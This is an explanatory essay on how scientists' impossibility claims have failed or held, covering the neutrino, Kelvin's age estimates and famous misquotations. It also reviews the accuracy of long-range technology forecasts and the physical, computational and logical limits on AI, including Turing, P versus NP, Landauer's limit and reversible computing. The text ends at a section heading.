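In 1934 the physicists Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated how rarely the neutrino, a particle Pauli had proposed to save energy conservation, would interact with matter. An experimenter would need a tank of liquid hydrogen 6 million billion miles across to be likely to stop one, according to Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed*. Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

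That distance is about 10¹⁹ metres, so a neutrino has roughly one chance in 10¹⁹ of interacting in any given metre of matter. A gram of radium, a strong laboratory source at the time, emits about 10¹¹ neutrinos a second. A metre-thick detector surrounding the radium would catch about one neutrino every three years, and nobody could have distinguished it from background radiation.

A large nuclear reactor can send about 10¹⁷ neutrinos a second through each square metre of a nearby detector. At the same odds, about one neutrino interacts every hundred seconds in a cubic metre. In 1956 Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan, working beside a reactor in South Carolina with a few hundred litres of water, recorded about three interactions an hour. Each interaction produced two flashes a few millionths of a second apart, which helped them separate neutrinos from the background. Reines later said he took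 up the search because everybody told him it could not succeed.

Bethe and Peierls had the physics right, and the word "practically" made their claim modest. But the claim depended on an unstated assumption that neutrino sources would stay about as weak as those of 1934. They could have used the same calculation to state how strong a source an experiment would need, which would have given experimenters a target, though nobody in 1934 knew how to meet it.

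### Kelvin's Sun and Kelvin's Earth

William Thomson, the later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining. Chemical burning was far too weak, since a Sun made of coal and oxygen would burn out in less than two thousand years. The best source he knew was gravity. As the matter of the Sun fell together, it would have turned gravitational energy into heat. For a ball of uniform density the total is

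*E* = (3/5) *GM*²/*R*,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass and *R* its radius. This comes to about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so

*t* = *E*/output ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 19 million years.

In 1862 Thomson thought the Sun could have been shining for up to about 100 million years, partly because a Sun with a denser centre would have released more energy. By 1887 he thought it rash to assume more than 20 million. Geologists and Charles Darwin argued for hundreds of millions of years.

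The arithmetic was sound, but the Sun had another source of energy. Turning hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass undergoes this change, it releases about 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough for some 10 billion years at the present output. Bethe worked out the main reactions in the late 1930s. In 1862 Thomson had said that his forecast of the Sun's future held only if there were no "sources now unknown to us", and he could have treated the geologists' evidence as a sign that such a source existed.

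Thomson also estimated the age of the Earth, and that argument failed for a different reason. He assumed that the Earth began as molten rock and had cooled by conduction through a rigid interior. The age is then

*t* = *T*²/(π*κg*²),

where *T* is how much hotter than the surface the rock was at the start, *g* is how fast the temperature now rises with depth, and *κ* measures how fast heat spreads through rock. With *T* at 3,900 °C, *g* at 36.5 °C per kilometre and *κ* at 37 square metres a year, the answer is just under 100 million years.

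Thomson's mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior is rigid. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if the deep interior can flow, it keeps carrying heat upwards, so the temperature near the surface still rises steeply with depth after billions of years. Perry needed no new physics to show this. Popular accounts blame the error on radioactivity, which was discovered in 1896 and heats the Earth from within, but adding that heat to Thomson's calculation changes the result very little, according to Science News.

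### The recurring errors

Four errors account for most of these failures. One is to assume that components will stay as they are. Newcomb assumed this about engines and wings, and the experts in Henderson's study assumed it about lenses and coatings. Thomson made the same error in 1855, when he extrapolated his forecast for the Atlantic cable from a badly run line.

Another mistake is to rule out one method and conclude that the whole task is impossible. Whittaker ruled out only two-valued instructions, and Rutherford ruled out only particle beams. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. He seems to have assumed that chemists need a sample. Within a few decades astronomers were identifying elements from the colours in starlight.

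People also set a stricter goal than the task requires. Bickerton required the fuel to escape the Earth along with the payload. Von Neumann, on Hermann's reading, required averages to add within every hidden group, but a theory only has to get them right for the groups that physicists can prepare.

The remaining error comes from undiscovered physics, as in Thomson's estimate of the Sun's age. Such an argument correctly rules out every known method and fails only because there is another that nobody has discovered yet.

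Clarke, who answered Bickerton, divided failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. Newcomb's case against flight was a failure of nerve, and Comte's claim about the stars was a failure of imagination.

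The division is useful, but a lack of "nerve" doesn't explain the errors well. Newcomb allowed for unknown discoveries, such as control of gravity or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, but misjudged what wood, cloth and a petrol engine could do. Von Neumann's assumption about averages had nothing to do with courage either. Thomson does not fit neatly into the other group, because in 1862 he did allow for an unknown source of energy. It is more useful for a forecaster to ask what it took to correct each argument.

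| Argument | Faulty premise | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson on the Earth, 1862 | The interior is rigid | Reasoning alone |
| Newcomb on flight, 1903 | Designs and engines stay as they are | Known facts and materials, then years of building and testing |
| Von Neumann on hidden variables, 1932 | Averages add within every hidden group | Reasoning alone |
| Whittaker on polarised light, 1943 | The hidden variable has two values | Reasoning alone |
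| Thomson on the Sun, 1862 | No stronger source of energy exists | The discovery of nuclear energy |
| Bethe and Peierls on the neutrino, 1934 | Sources stay weak | The discovery of fission, then a reactor |

An AI that reasoned well and knew the scientific literature could plausibly have found the faulty premise in each of the first four arguments. It could have listed the premises, tried to build a counterexample as Schrödinger did, and searched other fields for tools such as the algebra behind supersymmetry. Correcting the last two arguments would have required experimental results that did not yet exist.

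Even there, reasoning could have saved time. In 1934, the year of Bethe and Peierls's paper, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made a heavier element, but he had split some of the nuclei. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested this explanation, but nobody followed it up, and more than four years passed before Hahn and Strassmann's chemical experiments confirmed it. An AI that took her suggestion seriously could have recommended such experiments at once.

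Finding an error does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Hermann sent an early version of her criticism to several leading physicists in 1933, nearly two decades before Bohm's theory. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables, as Dieks reports. But he still thought there were strong physical grounds against them, and Hermann adopted that view the next year.

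## How much do the famous reversals prove?

People who expect AI to sweep away today's limits sometimes point to Newcomb's flying machine or Rutherford's moonshine. Their argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts have often called feasible things impossible.
2. Today's supposed limits resemble the ones that fell.
3. AI will add a great deal of problem-solving power.
4. Therefore many of today's limits will fall to AI.

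### Ten reversals out of how many?

Saying that experts are often wrong about impossibility can mean that they have been wrong many times, which is certainly true, or that they are wrong in a large share of cases. Arthur C. Clarke made the second kind of claim in his first law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke supported this with a series of failures such as Bickerton's, but to show that such scientists are usually wrong, he would also have had to count the ones who were right.

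An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there have been ten reversals, and a historian has found them all.

| Claims of impossibility (invented) | Reversed | Still standing | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

Every row has the same ten stories, so a reader who knows only the stories cannot tell whether experts are usually wrong or almost never wrong.

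Collections of bad predictions make this worse, because their editors leave out the good ones. Let *r* be the share of all impossibility claims that fail, *a* the chance that a failed claim gets into a collection, and *b* the chance that a correct one does. The share of failures in the collection is then

*ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*].

If only 5 per cent of claims fail, but editors include 90 per cent of the failures and 1 per cent of the rest (again invented figures), failures make up 83 per cent of the collection. If editors never include a correct claim, failures make up the whole collection, whatever *r* is.

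Even with complete historical records, it would be hard to decide which claims of impossibility to count. Patent examiners have rejected many designs for perpetual motion. Counting each rejection as a correct claim pushes the failure rate towards zero, while counting them all as one claim barely changes it. Many correct claims are also uninformative because nobody seriously disputed them. Some claims that stand today will be proved wrong later, so the failure rate looks lower than it is.

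Carefully argued claims that something is impossible seem to fail less often than casual ones. In a Straight Dope message board thread, *Things 'proved' to be impossible . . . that turned out to be true*, a parent who had struggled to think of examples asked for some. Apart from the age of the Sun and the speed of modems, readers mostly offered things that people had merely assumed were impossible, such as flying machines. A message board is a poor sample, but the participants were looking for reversals.

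### Things the experts never said

The same thread mentions two of the most popular bad predictions and, with good reason, calls them "ostensible". Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office, supposedly said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Nobody has found a record of him saying this, and his report for that year described a rising number of patents. A nearly identical line appears in a joke from about the same time in the British humour magazine *Punch*.

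The other is a remark attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Nobody has found a source for that either. It may be a garbled version of his son's statement to shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine from a sales trip and had received 18.

Some quotations are real but misleading. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker DEC, as an expert who underestimated computers. Olsen did say in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home, but he later explained that he meant a machine to run the household, controlling the lights and doors.

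Some genuine forecasting failures had little to do with expertise. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for science fiction, wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest. According to the Big Issue, the story appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

### Limits that held

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Inventors have kept proposing them for 250 years, and none of the machines has worked. The Academy also refused to look at further solutions to three ancient geometry problems: trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring a circle. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can solve any of them with only a compass and an unmarked ruler.

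The Academy was right on all four counts, although in 1775 nobody had proved the geometrical results, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Its members relied largely on a long record of failed attempts, which is generally weak evidence, because attempts at flight had also failed for centuries.

The speed-of-light limit has survived more recent challenges. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory, some 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Within months the team found that a badly connected optical cable had upset its timing. About thirty years earlier the American physicist Nick Herbert had proposed a faster-than-light telegraph that depended on copying the state of a single photon. While working out why it would fail, other physicists discovered another fundamental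 limit, which is that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

### Allowed by physics but still undone

A task can also remain undone for decades even though no law of nature prevents it. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, one of the first systematic attempts to forecast technology from expert opinion. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Six panels went through four rounds.

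The panel on scientific breakthroughs had a median date of 1986 for controlled fusion power, and half of its answers fell between 1980 and 2000. In 2026 no power station runs on fusion. In 2022 lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, and later shots did better. But firing the lasers once takes roughly 300 megajoules of electricity. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, is not due to run on its full-power fuel until 2039. Some private companies promise electricity much sooner.

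Concorde carried paying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It burned a great deal of fuel for about a hundred seats, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. No airline offers supersonic flights in 2026, but the American company Boom, whose small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, hopes to build a new supersonic airliner.

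Superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, would be far more useful if they worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure. In 1993 researchers found one that works at ordinary pressure up to about −140 °C, and no confirmed result at that pressure has come near room temperature since. Some hydrogen-rich compounds get much closer, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. In 2023 a Korean team claimed success with a material called LK-99, but other laboratories refuted the claim within weeks.

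The evidence that physics allows these things varies. The Sun runs on fusion, and Concorde carried passengers faster than sound. For the superconductor, the only evidence is that no known law forbids it, and there may be no suitable material.

Sometimes the obstacle is a lack of demand. Looking back at forecasts from the 1960s, Kay (1998) remarked in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery stores were feasible but people did not want them. He added that anyone extrapolating from the trends of 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and drugs than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

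Hardly anyone calls fusion power or supersonic airliners impossible, so the history of failed impossibility claims is little help in predicting when they will arrive. The accuracy of past forecasts that a technology was coming is more relevant.

### The accuracy of long-range forecasts

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. In the best-known test of such forecasts, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged how the items on that list had turned out. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti,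 2018) extracted statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Arb Research, a small consultancy, went through about a third of the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges' average mark was "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
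| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a predicted year | The event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 | A tested prototype, a product on sale or trial use anywhere, with part marks allowed | 76% |
| Arb Research | Predictions at least 30 years ahead | Paid scorers judged that it came true | About half for Asimov and Clarke, 35% for Heinlein |

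The scoring rules account for much of the difference between 14 and 76 per cent. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a device for 2020 and it arrived in 2003. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, since the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule required the device to arrive within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed forecasters' caveats. Their ten assessors, all senior civilian scientists with the US Army, marked the forecasts two years before they were due.

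The difficulty of the forecasts matters as much as the rule for scoring them. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item on Kahn and Wiener's list was, so there is nothing to compare the 45 per cent with. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives poorly. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. If they meant that this share would come true by 2000, as Muehlhauser thinks likely, they were badly overconfident.

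Scorers also disagree about what a forecast meant. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, partly because of autopilots, but changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 78 per cent of his predictions were exactly right, while the programmer Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent, though not necessarily for the same predictions.

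Forecasts about computing and communications have come true more often than forecasts in other fields. About 80 per cent of those on Kahn and Wiener's list came true, against less than half elsewhere. Kott and Perconti found an average of 87 per cent for technologies that gather or process information and 65 per cent for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could follow the trend. A forecaster who expected the same success rate for drugs or aircraft would have been disappointed.

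On the whole, these records do not suggest that experts are usually too pessimistic. RAND's panels expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* reports that contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast later judged their own predictions too optimistic. Fye and colleagues report that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long a technology would take.

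But lists like Kahn and Wiener's also have a selection effect. They contain only what the forecasters expected, so they can show that a promised technology failed to arrive, but not that an unexpected one did. Kott and Perconti recognise this and call for research on technologies that nobody forecast. Until somebody does that research, studies based on such lists will tend to make experts look more optimistic than they are.

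### How often do claims of impossibility fail?

None of these studies measures this. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comes closest. He compared Americans' predictions with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of change.

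If experts strongly tended to dismiss feasible inventions, their predictions of no change would probably be less accurate. Wise's result is therefore some evidence against the first premise, at least if "often" means a large share. But people predict no change for many reasons, such as cost or lack of interest, and few of them claim that change is impossible.

Other studies include a few negative forecasts. At least five of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements are negative. One was that networks would not have the capacity to distribute pictures on the battlefield, which was plainly wrong by 2020, when soldiers routinely watched video from drones. Another was that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s, and in general they were not. Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 study of mental health care, which predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the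 18 predictions were right, so from that total alone, anywhere from zero to five of the negative ones could have been wrong.

RAND's experts could answer "never", and that was the median answer for both a military force on the Moon and a "heliocentric strategic fleet", meaning armed spacecraft in orbit around the Sun. Neither exists in 2026, but that hardly tests the experts' judgment of what is feasible. A quarter of the panel expected the Moon force by 1999, and many of the others may have thought that governments would not want one. A 1967 treaty later banned military bases on the Moon. A future launch could also still prove either forecast wrong.

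A more promising source is Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel, which proposed 58 new systems and then dropped 26 because a majority thought them too hard to build, too ineffective, or both. A historian who could identify the ones the panel thought too hard to build, and check which now exist, would have a small sample of pessimistic technical forecasts that nobody had selected for being wrong. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts, and a collection that large might also include a useful number of negative ones.

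### Do today's limits resemble the ones that fell?

Some current limits surely resemble the ones that were overturned. Any current design limit has the same weakness as the forecast of 1.44 micrometres for chip printing. But the resemblance has to be shown case by case, and there are two general reasons to expect it to be weaker than it looks.

Physicists know more now than they did at the time of the famous reversals. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age was wrong because nobody in 1862 knew about nuclear energy. Most physicists now think they have found all the particles and forces that matter under ordinary conditions on Earth. If they are right, a new source of energy is much less likely to make possible a task that current physics forbids. They could be wrong, and complicated materials can still surprise physicists even when the underlying laws are known, as superconductors have repeatedly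 shown.

The other reason is that people tend to overcome the easier limits first, so the limits that remain are probably harder on average than those already overcome. Better tools, including AI, may make up for this.

Besides finding faulty premises, an AI might invent designs that nobody has tried. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects that within a year or two of starting work, a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably have developed spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems could become that capable quickly. But it objects that how soon they produce a given technology depends on how hard that technology is to develop, and people rarely try to estimate that difficulty.

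The famous reversals differed too much in difficulty for us to infer from them how hard another limit would be to overcome. Hermann needed only pen and paper to find the gap in von Neumann's proof, while getting from Szilard's idea to a working reactor took nine years and a large part of the world's refined uranium. A shortage of ideas was not always the main obstacle, either. A cleverer designer might have made Concorde quieter, but its operators also faced high fuel bills and laws against sonic booms, and any new aircraft takes time to test.

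People who argue that careful reasoning can foresee new technology face the selection problem too. Epoch AI's examples are Tsiolkovskiy's rocket calculations and Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years before anyone put it into practice. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to illustrate its point, and that counting the failed attempts might make the record look much worse.

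### What one reversal can refute

Defenders of the argument from history have a good reply to their opponents even if they claim only that experts have sometimes, rather than often, been wrong about what is impossible. Anyone who reasons "experts say it is impossible, therefore it is" assumes that experts are never wrong about impossibility. A single counterexample, such as the Wright brothers' flight, refutes that assumption, no matter how many times experts have been right, as they have been about perpetual motion machines.

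The refutation leaves a weaker rule untouched, that if experts call something impossible, it probably is. How strong that rule is depends on two rates:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (share of feasible tasks that experts call impossible ÷ share of infeasible tasks that they call impossible),

where the odds are those that the task is feasible. A reversal shows that the upper share is greater than zero, but not how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that a task seems as likely as not to be feasible, and that experts call 90 per cent of infeasible tasks impossible. If they also call 5 per cent of feasible tasks impossible, their verdict lowers the chance that the task is feasible from 50 per cent to about 5. If they say it of 45 per cent of feasible tasks, the chance falls only to 33 per cent.

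These shares depend more on the reasons for a verdict than on the reputation of the person who gives it. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. An expert who rules out a machine by showing that it would create energy from nothing is very unlikely to be wrong, but the risk of error is much greater when the expert, like Newcomb, has considered only one kind of machine.

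## Which limits bind any AI, and how much room is left below them?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists six kinds of limit that would bind even a superintelligence, defined as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. The six are physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic.

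### From physics to ignorance

Besides the speed of light, physics sets a limit on how fast anything can compute. Bremermann's limit, which follows from relativity and quantum mechanics, allows a mass *m* to process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy.

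Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. To learn whether a drug taken at 50 helps people live past 100, doctors have to wait fifty years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the result or can simulate the body well enough to skip the trial.

Rearranging matter takes energy as well as time. Any process that extracts a tonne of iron from iron oxide needs at least 6.6 billion joules of work, or enough fuel to supply that work.

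Ignorance limits prediction because no measurement is perfectly precise. If each collision on a billiard table multiplies any error in a ball's position by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to ten centimetres after five collisions. A player who measures ten times more precisely can predict only one more collision.

An agent can also learn only so much from what it observes. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No other agent does better on average over all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more. A specialised program can still beat AIXI at a particular task. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to know which of infinitely many programs ever produce an answer.

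### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run for ever. The proof assumes that such a checker, *H*, exists. Another program, *D*, could then use *H* to check whether any program *p* would stop when given its own text as input. *D* runs for ever if *p* would stop, and stops otherwise. When *D* is given its own text, it must therefore run for ever if it stops and stop if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

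A halting checker would have been very useful to mathematicians. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. By determining whether the program ever stops, the checker would settle whether such a number exists. Kurt Gödel proved a related theorem, that any consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable.

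These theorems bind an AI only if it is a program or something a program could simulate. Most researchers think a program could simulate any physical process, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may be an exception. The theorems also leave a lot of room. Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but engineers often prove that a particular program will.

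### P versus NP

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may still take too long. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check its length, but showing that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

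Trying every route would have been hopeless, because *n* places have (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips. For 60 places, that is about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the set of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The question "Is there a round trip of at most 855,597 units?" is in NP because the route itself is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two sets are the same. The round-trip problem is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for all its cases could be used to solve every other NP problem efficiently.

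Most experts believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no AI will have an efficient method that finds the shortest route on every map. But this limit applies to the worst cases, and the researchers did find the shortest route on the Swedish map. Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions are often good and need far less computation than the worst case requires.

Approximation has limits too. One example is the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving every problem in NP. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the next day that Lean, a program that checks each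 step of a proof, had accepted it, but that apparently no human yet understood it (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger belief about hard problems, has probably just been disproved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. The hypothesis holds that the worst-case time grows exponentially, like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of *n*. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed a faster algorithm. The proof checker Lean has confirmed a slightly slower version of OpenAI's, which would still refute the hypothesis, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise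 an independent review. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

He has good reason, because an algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still be far too long. Suppose an algorithm took 2^√*n* steps for *n* switches, a simpler formula than those in the papers. It would need about a million steps for 400 switches, but about 10³⁰ for 10,000. The result would therefore leave open whether P equals NP.

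It did lower Aaronson's confidence that they differ, from 97 to 95 per cent, but he raised it to 96 after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products, for every square table of numbers. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

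### What the list leaves open

Genewein and colleagues call all six limits fundamental, but their entries differ a great deal in how certain they are. The table sorts them.

| Limit | Theorems | Well-tested laws | Conjectures and present obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | | The speed of light; the energy cost of erasing a bit | Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound, which no device has come near enough to test |
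| Real time | | | The lack of simulations good enough to replace long experiments |
| Manipulation of matter | | Conservation of energy; the second law of thermodynamics | The speed of today's machines and builders |
| Ignorance | AIXI's optimality as a learner | Quantum uncertainty | The precision of today's instruments |
| Complexity | Chess on ever larger boards takes exponential time in the worst case | | P ≠ NP |
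| Logic | Turing's and Gödel's | | That a program could simulate any physical process |

The entries in the last column could still change. For example, better simulation would remove part of the real-time limit, so that part is technological by the definitions used here.

Genewein and colleagues caution that the list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Nothing on the list forbids curing ageing. The second law of thermodynamics makes an isolated object decay, but a body takes in food and gives off heat, so it can repair itself while entropy increases elsewhere. Hydra, small freshwater animals, seem to do this indefinitely, since their death rate in the laboratory does not rise with age.

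Hydra show that living tissue can maintain itself, but not that any treatment could make a human body do the same. The task also needs a precise definition, since it could mean changing an embryo's genes so that the person ages more slowly or halting ageing in someone of 70, and one may be possible without the other. Even if both are possible, the list doesn't show how many kinds of damage a treatment would have to repair.

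### Landauer's limit

Where a limit has a numerical value, the headroom can be calculated as a ratio, as with the Atlantic cable. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, does this for AI by estimating how much further effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) could grow through better chips, more chips and better software.

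The limit for chips comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information costs energy. Imagine a box at temperature *T* with a single gas molecule inside. If the molecule is in the left half, it stands for 0, and if it is in the right half, it stands for 1. To erase the bit, push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule must be in the left half, wherever it started. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume is the integral of the pressure from *V*/2 to *V*, which is

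*W* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The molecule ends up with the same average energy as before, so all of the work leaves the box as heat.

Landauer's limit applies to every kind of memory. Erasing a bit turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature *T* requires at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. In 2012 physicists tested this with a glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. The average heat approached Landauer's limit as they erased the bit more slowly, but never fell below it.

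One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that a chip works with 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two numbers into one, so it erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

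Ten erasures per operation is very low. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, most of which lose information. At 300 erasures per operation, the headroom falls to a factor of about 100,000.

An ordinary chip also wastes more energy than Landauer's minimum at each gate, because it turns the energy of a signal into heat whenever the signal switches, and the signal must be strong enough to stand out from the random motion of the atoms. The chance that this motion flips a signal of energy *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). To keep errors down to one in 10²⁰, *E* must be about 46*kT*, or 66 times Landauer's minimum. With both corrections, the headroom is a factor of about 1,500.

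That is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate, which Forethought also cites, that chips like today's could improve about 200-fold. The corrections reflect limits of design, since a different circuit could avoid some of the erasures and recover some of the signal's energy. But gaining most of the 6.5 orders of magnitude would require very different chips.

Cooling a chip on Earth does not avoid the limit, because the refrigerator needs at least as much energy as the chip saves. In space, a computer could radiate its heat directly from a cold surface. At 30 kelvin it could erase ten times as many bits per joule as at 300. But a surface at 30 kelvin gives off 10,000 times less heat per square metre, so the computer would need a thousand times the area to erase bits at the same rate, even though it would produce only a tenth of the heat.

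### Why reversible computing escapes the limit

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do. An AND gate does lose information. It outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three pairs of inputs.

A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original values. Every output corresponds to exactly one input, so the number of possible states does not shrink, and the second law does not require the gate to release any heat.

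The intermediate results would soon fill the memory, however, and erasing them would use the energy that Landauer's limit requires. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The computer calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state.

This takes more memory and at least twice as many steps. Real circuits also lose energy to resistance, and they lose less per step when they run more slowly, so an efficient reversible computer would need many slow chips to do the work of a few fast ones. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but none that compete with ordinary chips. Forethought says reversible computing could go beyond its estimate but doesn't say by how much.

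### Energy for more chips

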